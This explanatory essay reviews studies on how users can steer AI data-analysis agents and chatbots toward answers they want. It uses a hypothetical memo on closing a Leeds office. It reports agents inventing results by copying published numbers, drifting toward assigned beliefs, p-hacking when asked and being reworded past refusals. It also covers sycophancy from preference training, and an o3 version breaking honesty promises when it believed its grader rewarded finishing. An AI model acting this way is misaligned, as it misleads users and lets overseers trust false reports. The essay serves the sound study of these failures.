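*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) shows how a user could get the answer she wants in fewer attempts. In the study, 150 Claude agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American investment fund. The agents disagreed through the same kinds of choices that human analysts make, though over a narrower range. Often one choice mattered far more than the rest. For trading volume, whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates. The two Claude models used, Opus and Sonnet, also differed consistently in which measures they chose. A user who notices such a pattern can ask for the measure that suits her, and the request will look like an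 ordinary technical instruction.

### Will everyone get the same answer?

Some researchers worry, conversely, that AI will make results too alike because everyone uses the same few models. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested this with newer agents. They asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. Each agent did the whole analysis twenty times, with no memory of earlier runs.

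Overall, the agents' methods were not noticeably more uniform than people's. Codex tried about as many statistical specifications per run as a human team, and Claude Code tried about three times as many as Codex. None of their specifications exactly matched a human one. But Codex's specifications resembled one another more than the human teams' did, and both agents rarely included Eastern European countries. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

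With neutral instructions, 35 of the 40 runs concluded that the data didn't support the hypothesis. The spread in Bertran and colleagues' results might lead one to expect much less agreement, but their study used different models and asked a different question.

Someone who wants a dissenting result could still use one of the five dissenting runs. Claude Code found support in 2 of its 20 runs, the same 10% rate as in the worked example. It is reasonable to assume the runs were independent, because each started afresh on the same question. At that rate, someone who wanted support would have about a 41% chance of getting it within five runs and 88% within twenty. With only twenty runs, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Gao and Xiao spent $1,558 on 450 runs, or about $3.50 each, so twenty runs would cost roughly $70.

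She might not even need a second run. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, and about ten of them were statistically significant in the direction of the hypothesis. She could take a report that found no support for the hypothesis and copy out only those ten estimates.

### From labels to advice

None of these experiments involved asking a model whether to close an office. Varying the model and prompt until the advice fits would probably be easier in some ways, and harder in others, than doing the same with labels.

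Getting the desired answer may be easier with advice than with labelling, because advice involves more judgement. Baumann and colleagues found a risk as low as 5% for recognising humour but above 65% for tasks such as judging political ideology, at least with some models. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also found that prompts with the same meaning gave less consistent labels on interpretive tasks. In business research, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that restructuring the clauses of a prompt about investors shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, although swapping in synonyms made little difference. The Leeds manager can also vary which facts she supplies, whereas every configuration in the labelling experiments used the same texts.

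Reversing a memo's recommendation by varying the prompt may be harder than reversing a research finding, because a memo has no significance threshold. A new prompt that changes the labels on a few dozen tweets can move a result from just missing significance to just reaching it, which reverses the headline finding. In a memo on whether to close the Leeds office, the same small shift might only change "on balance" to "narrowly". A recommendation is most likely to flip when the case is close, and choosing wrongly between two nearly equal options does less damage than closing an office that should clearly stay open.

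Models may also agree more about advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studied forecasting, which is closer to what the board needs than labelling tweets is. It compared the errors of a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If closure decisions are similar, the manager would gain much less from asking three chatbots than from asking three colleagues.

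Another difficulty in applying the formulas to advice is that there may be no true answer t. Two sensible directors might never agree about Leeds, and then nobody can calculate the risk of a false conclusion. Feasibility still makes sense, because researchers can check whether at least one reasonable configuration recommends closure. To measure it, they could give ten models the same hundred closure files with neutral prompts and count the files on which the models disagreed about closing the office.

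## Experiments that tell an AI analyst which answer is wanted

An agent that knows which answer the user wants can run many versions of an analysis for her, choose one that gives that answer and report only that one. The Leeds manager could then truthfully tell the board that she had asked for one analysis and received one.

Someone who has already made a decision might reveal the answer they want by stating a belief, showing the AI agent the result they expect, or asking outright for an analysis that supports that decision. Researchers have tested all three on agents that analyse data. Asking outright changed some agents' conclusions a great deal, but the experiments gave conflicting results on whether stating a belief has any effect.

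### Agents with opposite beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposite beliefs about four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each question came with a real dataset. The immigration dataset combined a survey of about 152,000 people in 46 countries between 1985 and 2016 with figures on immigration to each country.

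The agents were copies of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. A system prompt described each one as a scientist with a particular view, for example that immigration laws should be much tougher, or much looser. It ended with an instruction to analyse the data "rigorously using your best statistical judgment". The researchers did not tell any agent to p-hack or to report a particular result.

Each agent ran ten specifications in each of ten rounds. A specification is one complete set of choices about what to measure, whom to include, which statistical method to use and which other factors to adjust for. The agent could look at its earlier results when designing the next ten specifications, and after the last round it picked one of the 100 as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief on each question, 160 in all, and kept the 137 reports in which a separate AI reviewer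 found no major error.

On immigration, the agents estimated how much support for government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Agents with the pro-immigration belief tended to report that support rises, while those with the anti-immigration belief tended to report that it falls. The average gap was 2.0 percentage points of support. Among 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same survey, the gap between teams with opposite views was 2.8 points. The agents' beliefs also shifted their findings in the expected direction on the other three questions.

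The agents differed from one another even more in how certain their results looked. A z-score divides an estimate by its margin of uncertainty, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its z-score is above about 2 or below about −2. The gap in average z-scores was 0.6 for the human teams and 5.7 for the agents. A gap of 5.7 is wide enough for a clearly significant fall in support at one end and a clearly significant rise at the other.

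To test whether the agents would disagree even without a real effect, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any true link with people's attitudes. The gap shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear, so the agents could still reach opposite findings. The gap was probably larger with the real data because different measures of immigration gave conflicting results.

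Like Murrie and colleagues' experiment on forensic experts, this one compares two opposing sides, so the gap between them doesn't show how far each side moved. Miao and colleagues did run agents with no stated belief, but used them to map the range of possible results.

### How a belief becomes a finding

After the first round, agents with opposite beliefs had nearly identical results. The gap grew from round to round as they tried different things, a stage the researchers call exploration. It grew again when each agent chose its main finding, which they call selection. Both stages contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

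The agents' choice of immigration measure shows how exploration worked. An analyst can count the immigrants already living in a country (the stock) or those arriving (the flow), and either choice is respectable. In this dataset, stock measures strongly favoured the conclusion that immigration reduces support for welfare, while flow measures favoured the conclusion that it increases support. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using a flow measure that anti-immigration agents had, and they were less likely to use a stock measure. More generally, the more a choice favoured finding an increase, the more pro-immigration agents tended to use it relative to anti-immigration agents.

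Two agents with opposite beliefs ran much the same simple comparison across countries, and both got small negative estimates. In its working notes, the anti-immigration agent recorded its estimates as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent noted that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that countries with more immigrants also differ in other ways that could affect attitudes. It planned to compare each country with itself over time instead.

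That objection is sensible, and a statistician with no view on immigration might well raise it. Someone who read only the pro-immigration agent's notes would see a careful analyst. They could see the bias only by comparing those notes with the other agent's, because that agent did not raise the objection to a similar estimate.

The pro-immigration agent's plan to compare countries with themselves wasn't a reliable way to get a positive result, since across all the specifications this made a negative result somewhat more likely. The agent may therefore have had no specific method for getting a positive result. Checking unwelcome estimates harder than welcome ones, and then trying something else, would be enough to produce a bias over ten rounds.

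The agents were also fairly restrained in selecting convenient findings. The middle 95% of all the immigration specifications covered a range of about 0.040. The gap between the two sides was half as wide, but would probably have been at least as wide as that range if every agent had reported its most favourable result. This restraint would make the bias harder to notice in any one report.

A single AI agent's search drifts towards its assigned belief, as human experts did, and the same agent then selects from the results, as the experts' clients did. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a manager could buy one for each side for less than $4 and show the board only the one she liked.

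### Showing the agent the expected answer

A user can also reveal which answer she wants by giving the agent a document that contains it. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, using a task that should leave little room for opinion. They gave agents the original data and code from 54 published studies and asked them to run the code and report particular results, such as a number from a table.

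Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because the necessary data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this. In the researchers' example of such a task, the agent is told to answer "No Data" in that case. They tested Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, three times in each of three conditions. The agent had only the data and code in the first condition, and also had the published paper in the second. The third added a prompt that favoured results close to the published ones.

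| Correct answers | Data and code only | With the paper | With the paper and the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, impossible tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

The prompt didn't lower overall accuracy and even seemed to raise Codex's. But on the impossible tasks, both agents sometimes invented output, using numbers from the paper in place of results they couldn't calculate.

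Alizadeh and colleagues blame the prompt for this, but their figures support that only for Codex. Each agent attempted ten impossible tasks three times in each condition. Codex got 27 of 30 attempts right with the paper alone and 18 when it also had the prompt. Claude Code got 19 right with the paper alone and 21 with the prompt added, so most of its loss of accuracy came from having access to the published answer. Ten tasks are too few to measure either effect precisely.

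Codex's overall accuracy improved with the prompt because it answered more of the tasks. With the paper alone, it gave no answer to 12.2% of them, usually because it couldn't get the code to run. With the prompt, that fell to 0.5%. In both conditions, it was right on about 74.5% of the tasks it answered.

Some of the extra correct answers may not have come from running the code. On every task that was possible, the correct answer was the published one, so an agent that copied it from the paper would have scored the same as one that calculated it. The researchers can be sure of copying only on the impossible tasks, where copying gave the wrong answer.

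A request can produce this effect without sounding improper. In the researchers' example, a lead scientist asks for a reproduction to align with the published findings. The manager in Leeds might upload a consultant's old report on the office "for context", along with this year's figures. If the client list were missing, the agent should reply that it can't estimate how much business the closure would lose. These results suggest that it might instead use the consultant's estimate, which the board would mistake for a new calculation.

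### Asking outright

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two coding agents would search for the results a user wanted. According to Miao and colleagues, instructions that leaned towards a result produced only modest shifts, but explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates. The agents refused some requests to p-hack. Daley and colleagues, whose own agent at Meta had received similar requests from staff, cite the study as evidence that users could get past these refusals by reframing a request.

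A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe from misuse. A prospective buyer might bluntly ask a product to fake a result and see it refuse, but employees would be unlikely to phrase a request that way, because they rarely think of what they are doing as faking a result.

Bertran and colleagues measured the effect of openly asking for a particular answer on a larger scale. Their agents received either neutral instructions or one of four other framings. One framing called the hypothesis plausible, and another called it implausible. The other two asked the agent to look for support, one within conventional practice and the other with open encouragement to p-hack. The share of analyses that found support was higher when the prompt encouraged p-hacking than when it called the hypothesis implausible, by 34 percentage points for the question on television news and 66 points for the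 one on whether AI help slows programmers down. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

Open pressure also made the work worse. The AI auditor rejected 23% of the analyses with neutral instructions and 57% of those with the strongest request. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 5% and 48%. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the differences between framings but didn't eliminate them. A manager who pushes hard may need a few extra attempts to get an analysis that would survive a check, but she is unlikely to be deterred at these prices.

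### The same numbers with a new conclusion

An agent can also satisfy the user without changing its calculations much. In their immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues also prompted Claude Code and Codex to favour results that fitted the claim that immigration reduces support for social policy.

With the request, 18 of 20 Claude Code runs supported the claim, up from 2 without it. Yet the agent's estimates hardly changed. On average, the share of a run's estimates that were significantly negative, as the claim predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of supportive Codex runs rose only from 3 to 5.

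Claude Code changed how it drew a conclusion from the estimates. In 11 of the 20 neutral runs, its plan stated what would count as support, such as a significant negative effect on at least four of six measures. None of those 11 runs found support. In the runs with the request, only 8 plans contained such a rule. Most of the runs without one found support, and Alizadeh and colleagues therefore attribute the reversal mainly to missing rules.

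But the counts also imply that a written rule gave little protection. Eighteen runs found support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also found support. Sometimes the agent seems to have written a rule and then ignored it. Ten of the neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only two did so after the request. In one run, the agent admitted that the answer depended on which summary it used, then chose the more lenient one over the test its plan had called for.

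The Leeds board's finance director could check every figure in the memo against the accounts, find them all correct, and still miss the bias, which would be in the sentence that turns a modest saving and a large lease penalty into "the case for closure is clear". She would be more likely to catch it if someone had written down beforehand how large a saving would justify closing the office, and if she compared the memo with that figure herself.

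Codex's weak response to the same request shows that a test of one product may reveal little about another, even when both do the same task with the same data.

### Why a belief mattered in one study and not in others

Miao and colleagues found a large gap from belief alone, while Asher and colleagues found that leaning instructions did little. The contrast with Alizadeh and colleagues is even sharper, because they used the same immigration survey. In a separate set of 40 runs, they introduced the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimate for both agents moved slightly away from the belief, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs that found support rose from 5 to 9 out of 40, which could easily be chance.

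The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

| Study | Beliefs compared | How the agent worked | What the researchers measured | Effect of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Two opposites | Ten rounds, with a reminder in each | The one estimate the agent chose from 100 | Large gap |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Anti-immigration or none stated | A written plan, then one analysis | The average of all estimates, and the conclusion | None detectable |
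| Bertran and colleagues | Hypothesis called plausible or implausible | One analysis of a quantity fixed in advance | The conclusion | Modest |

The number of rounds is probably the most important difference. In Miao and colleagues' persona study, the belief had almost no effect in the first round, which matches what the other studies found. The gap appeared only as the agents saw their results, revised their approach and tried again. But each round began with an instruction to recall their perspective on the question, so the growing gap could come from the repeated searching, the repeated reminders, or both.

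Running many specifications doesn't seem to be enough on its own. In the neutral condition of the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, more than the persona agents had produced after five rounds. But it usually followed a plan written before it saw any results, and nobody told it to rethink its approach after every ten estimates.

The results also depend on what the researchers measured and compared. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all of an agent's estimates, so their figure could reflect bias in which analyses the agent explored, but not in which estimate it preferred. They also compared agents given a belief with agents given none. If the two opposing beliefs in the persona study shifted the estimates equally, comparing one of them with a neutral agent would have shown only half the gap.

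Bertran and colleagues told their agents exactly which quantity to estimate, but that alone may not explain why the belief had little effect in their study. Miao and colleagues also ran a version in which every agent had to estimate the effect of the stock of immigrants on a combined measure of support for welfare, and they still found a similar gap. The agents could no longer choose between stocks and flows, but they could still choose the countries, years, statistical method and adjustments.

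The prompts also differed. Miao and colleagues describe theirs as stating only a belief, but in the pro-immigration version the scientist also approached empirical analysis "from this perspective" and trusted their own judgement about which findings were most credible. This comes close to giving the agent permission to favour some results over others. The prompt from Alizadeh and colleagues stated only a belief and a policy preference.

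The choice of model might also explain part of the difference. The main persona experiment used Sonnet 4.6, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which may respond less to an assigned belief. But Miao and colleagues found a similar gap with Codex running GPT-5.4, so it isn't limited to Claude.

The most likely explanation is that a stated belief has little effect when an agent plans an analysis and carries it out once, but a much larger one when the agent repeatedly revises its work and then picks a single result. No experiment has changed these features one at a time. One could test this by rerunning the persona study without the reminders, and then with a plan the agent had to follow. At $1.68 per run, 40 more agents would cost less than $70 for each version.

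If this explanation is right, the Leeds manager would do little harm by mentioning once that she thinks the office should close. She would do more by spending an afternoon questioning each unwelcome figure, asking the agent to look again and finally telling it to keep the best version, even if every question she asked was reasonable. A system prompt telling the chatbot to "support the company's cost programme" would have a similar influence, since it would be present throughout the conversation, as the scientists' beliefs were.

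## Whether honesty training holds when the user only wants agreement

Developers try to train models not to drift towards the user's view. This is hard partly because the training that made chatbots pleasant to use also rewarded them for agreeing with users. Even a model that never flattered anyone could write the Leeds manager's one-sided case if she asked for it.

### How ratings came to reward agreement

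People's ratings shape much of how chatbots respond. A developer shows crowd workers two replies to the same request and asks which is better. The developer then trains a second model, called a preference model, on many thousands of these choices to predict which replies people will like. The chatbot is trained by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's scores as the reward.

Human ratings can reward a model for agreeing with users even when nobody asks for flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's ratings data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, and then estimated how well each feature predicted which reply crowd workers chose. Matching the user's views was consistently one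 of the best predictors, but the effect was small, as no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The crowd workers also favoured truthful replies.

Training can make a small lean much larger. Suppose crowd workers choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time. A typical preference model turns this into a score difference of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. During reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty, with a weight called β, that discourages the chatbot from moving far from its earlier behaviour. If training reaches its theoretical optimum,

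new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(0.24/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise about elevenfold, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree about 92% of the time. Real training may produce a much smaller increase, and the reward for truthfulness can counteract it.

Raters can reward agreement even if they don't enjoy flattery. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive replies that agreed with them. Crowd workers compared these with replies that explained the error. They were judging on behalf of an imaginary user and couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the true reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest ones, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive false reply higher 45% of the time. So some of the reward for agreement comes from raters who can't tell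 that the agreeable reply is wrong, and asking them to value honesty more wouldn't fix that.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so ratings were not the only cause. Some kinds of sycophancy then grew during that stage.

At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three sets of ratings to calculate how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from a public site for comparing chatbots, and only 1.5 in a dataset from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. That weakens the idea that people simply like flattery, but a model trained on many such cases could still learn that agreeing earns a high score whether or not the user is right.

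### From ratings to written rules

Developers now also train models to follow written standards. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution in training, both to generate data and to rank replies. A reply that a crowd worker would have liked can then be ranked lower because it breaks a rule against empty praise.

Written standards can also reintroduce agreement if they describe it as kindness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with each guide and, separately, with a guide for the opposite value. On average, the models trained for values such as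 supportiveness agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral guide.

The researchers chose those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had no consistent effect. The experiment is a good warning about careless wording, but it can't show how much sycophancy such guides cause in real products.

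In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, published by OpenAI, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the company's models on 596 short conversations covering every text-only part of the Model Spec, its rules for model behavior. An AI grader judged that GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Honesty and transparency were among the areas that improved, though some of the increase came from changes to the Spec after OpenAI had trained the older models.

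These conversations consist of everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe deliberately left out tricks and adversarial users, so a model could score well and still give way to a manager who keeps pushing. The score also counts obedience, so a model would lose marks for refusing to write a one-sided argument if a test asked for one.

### What the rules ask of a model

In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to be a "firm sounding board" that will disagree with the user when it should. By default, the model must not mislead the user, the developer or third parties, either by making false statements or by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding". That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI has since announced two revisions and describes neither as changing the rule on lying.

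In the Spec, OpenAI also tells the model to argue almost any side on request. In one example, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. The answer OpenAI presents as correct makes the argument with no caveat, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation.

Similarly, a company that builds a product on the model may instruct it to answer from a particular point of view, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. If the insurer did this, the Leeds manager could sincerely ask for advice and be misled herself, even though the model was following the rules.

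Anthropic's constitution forbids the model from creating false impressions through selective emphasis, but exempts text that both the user and the model know is a performance.

### An honest case under a dishonest heading

A model could follow both companies' rules and still write the memo the manager needed. It would treat her request for an assessment "setting out why closure is the right step" as a request to argue one side. It would give the true points in favour, such as the rent saved, with correct figures, and leave out the lease penalty and the two clients, as an advocate might. The omissions wouldn't mislead the manager, because she supplied both facts herself.

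Once she sends the memo to the board as an "Assessment", it gives the directors a false impression, even though every sentence in it is true. The exemption for performances applies only when the audience knows it is watching one. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the example of Diplomacy, a board game whose players have agreed that they may lie to one another, but the directors in the Leeds case have made no such agreement.

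OpenAI's default mentions third parties, which could include the board. But the manager never told the model about a board, and even if she had, she could override the default with an explicit instruction.

A model has three obvious ways to respond to a request like hers. It can refuse, write the case and label it as one-sided, or write the case without the label.

A refusal has the advantage that the manager can't edit it. But most people who want one-sided text have a decent reason. They may be writing a speech, preparing for a debate or, like the finance director, answering someone else's memo. The model can't distinguish them from someone planning to mislead a board, so it would have to refuse them all or guess. The manager could also get round a refusal by rewording her request, as users did with the agents that refused to p-hack.

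The argument for complying is that the manager is responsible for what she tells the board, and the AI should no more be expected to object than a word processor would be. OpenAI comes close to this position for developers. It tells the model to follow their instructions without trying to "police the truth", and warns that using the output to mislead people may break its usage policies. But this leaves enforcement to OpenAI, which will never see the board papers, though it might see the conversation.

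Labeling a one-sided memo barely inconveniences an honest user. The model could title the memo "The case for closing the Leeds office" and state in the first line that it doesn't weigh the arguments against closing. A manager could delete the label in seconds, but that would be hard to explain as an oversight, and the log may still hold the original. A label would also help when well-meaning managers forward whatever the chatbot wrote. It would be out of place in a wedding speech or an advertisement, where the audience already knows the text is one-sided.

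Labelling therefore looks like the best default for documents that somebody might mistake for neutral analysis. Refusal makes sense in fewer cases, when the user asks the model to hide that the decision has already been made. If the manager wrote "make it read as though we haven't decided yet", she would be explicitly asking the model to create a false impression.

### Asking with and without pressure

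When a model gives the wrong answer a user wants, it may have changed its answer to agree with the user, or it may have been unable to answer correctly anyway. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking the same question with and without pressure to agree.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested how five chatbots responded to users' opinions and objections. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The chatbots also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

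Those models are long obsolete. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 later ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, though newer models have since overtaken these too. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user made a doubtful claim, and counted how often each model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rate ranged from 0.2% for the best model to 48% for the worst.

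They then put a one-paragraph profile of the user in the system prompt, which is roughly what a chatbot with a memory of its user does. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile fitting the person making the claim. A long earlier conversation about the user's life and interests also raised agreement, by about 2 points.

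The user's attitude may matter more than the profile. Without a profile, the average rate was 14% when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34% when the user didn't. Part of this gap could come from the method, because the messages differed and the grader took the user's openness into account. The result is still unwelcome for decisions already made, since a manager who has drafted the letter ending the lease is unlikely to sound open to disagreement.

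### Where an opinion enters the model

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied how a user's opinion changes the answers of three small open models. They chose factual questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion. Language models process text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads that move information from one part of the text to another. The researchers copied internal activity from the plain version of a question into the version with the opinion, one layer or one head at a time, to see which ones restored the right answer.

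In the Llama model, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model did not settle on an answer until layer 17. A small group of early heads carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions. In the other two models, the opinion was spread across more heads.

In these models, the user's opinion changed which answer the model retrieved. The models did not first work out the right answer and then hide it to please the user. If larger models work the same way, teaching a model to report its answer truthfully would not be enough, because the user's opinion would already have influenced the answer.

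The question "Are you sure?" names no preferred answer, and it worked through a separate set of attention heads, which suppressed the model's original correct answer and promoted another. A model trained to withstand stated opinions could therefore still give in to doubt. The Leeds manager could exploit that without revealing what she wanted, by asking "Are you sure?" about the lease penalty and accepting everything else.

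### Models that lean towards their own answer

A model can also resist the user too much, or at least push towards its own view. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt or whether a small team should keep its code in one repository. They first made each model pick a side, which they treated as its own position. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for each side. They also told it that the user was leaning towards one side and wanted help thinking the question through. Two AI judges scored how strongly each reply supported either side, from −4 to 4.

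All six models argued either side at nearly full strength, whichever one they had picked. They differed widely when the user wanted help thinking. The table shows their average support for the user's leaning on 50 public policy questions, calculated from the researchers' results.

| Model | User leans the model's way | User leans the other way | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 3.3 | 2.7 | 25% |
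| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.1 | 2.6 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.9 | 2.6 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT backed the user almost regardless of the models' own positions, so someone who had already decided would get more reasons and no pushback. Claude and Muse mostly declined to reach a verdict. Grok strongly supported users who already leaned towards its position and, on average, gave the others no support. On student debt, all six of its replies began with "No", whichever way the user leaned.

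This pull towards the model's own side was weakest on policy questions and more than four times as strong on moral dilemmas. Across all topics, replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side, and 16% when it had picked the same side. Models told the user that they had a view of their own in only 15% of the critical replies. Claude did so most often, in 42% of its critical replies.

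A model can have a position even when it follows the user. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the three models with public weights. On policy questions, it was right 88% of the time about which side Ministral had picked, compared with 53% for guessing, even though Ministral's replies hardly showed it. Pushing the internal activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice of two of the three models on questions where the user wanted help, but changed almost nothing when the models were arguing a side on request.

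These models had little or no time to reason before replying, and each conversation lasted one turn, so the results may not hold for a long discussion. None of the questions was about closing an office. But the study shows why training a model to stand up to the user isn't enough to make its advice neutral. If a manager who wanted to close offices chose a model that tended to favour cutting costs, a test for sycophancy would not detect that bias.

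### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

A model may also resist the user because doing so earned high scores in training. When an automatic grader supplies the scores, the model can learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards honesty, such a model looks the same as an honest one.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model is following what its grader rewards or what its developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both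 copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. By the late stage, whether the model kept its word depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted, even when that went against OpenAI's leaders.

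A model that has learned that graders punish flattery may push back against the manager whether or not she likes it, which could work in the Leeds board's favour. But a grader can reward only what it can see. If it reads a memo without the lease, it might give high marks to a confident, well-organised case for closure, and a model trained that way would learn to write one.

It also makes good results on honesty tests less reassuring. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognised a test of this kind and sided with the user because they expected the test to reward it. Such a model might behave well in an evaluation but differently with a manager who clearly isn't grading it for honesty. But the o3 versions in the experiment had no safety training, so the figures don't show how often a released model would break such a promise.

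### False facts, selective emphasis and open advocacy

How much honesty training would protect the Leeds board depends on whether the chatbot can check what the manager tells it. If she says the lease has no exit penalty when the lease it has been given shows one, good training can help a lot, and the models in Meta's tests differed so much that a buyer who cares about this has a real choice. If she claims instead that the landlord has agreed to waive the penalty, even the most honest model has no way to check.

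Selective emphasis is harder to train away than false statements, because somebody has to judge which facts the reader needed. Accurate text can mislead even when nobody intends it to. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), people with medical training answered exam questions, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answers. The analyses helped overall, but among people who had started with the right answer, 5.6% switched to a wrong one after reading an analysis that reached the right answer. One participant changed a correct answer because the AI had stressed that earwax might be causing hearing loss the patient hadn't noticed.

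The tests of agreement described above don't measure whether a model leaves out a fact the user would rather not see. A developer could test this with a hundred files on proposed closures, each containing one serious drawback to closing. The developer would ask for a neutral assessment of each file twice, mentioning in only one request that the manager favours closure, and count how many assessments in each set included the drawback.

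When the manager openly asks for the case for closing Leeds, honesty training gives the board almost no protection, because the developer allows the model to write that kind of case. Better models will write more convincing ones. They will argue just as well for keeping Leeds open, but someone on the board has to know to ask for that argument.

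## Experiments on people who use AI advice or hand decisions to AI

A memo helps the Leeds manager only if it makes the closure easier to decide on or to defend afterwards. Researchers have tested both possibilities, usually by giving people a short scenario and varying whether an AI, a human expert or nobody advised the decision-maker.

### Advice that matches what people already think

Officials who take advice from a computer might follow it even when other evidence shows that it is mistaken, which psychologists call automation bias. Or they might follow it only when it matches what they already believe, which is called selective adherence. If automation bias were common, AI would often change decisions, but if selective adherence were common, AI would mostly support decisions that people would have made anyway.

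Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for both in the Netherlands. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) reported two experiments, and the version published in 2023 added a third. Participants made decisions about the employment of school teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

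| Participants | Relied more on the algorithm than on the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No | Yes, whoever gave the advice |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

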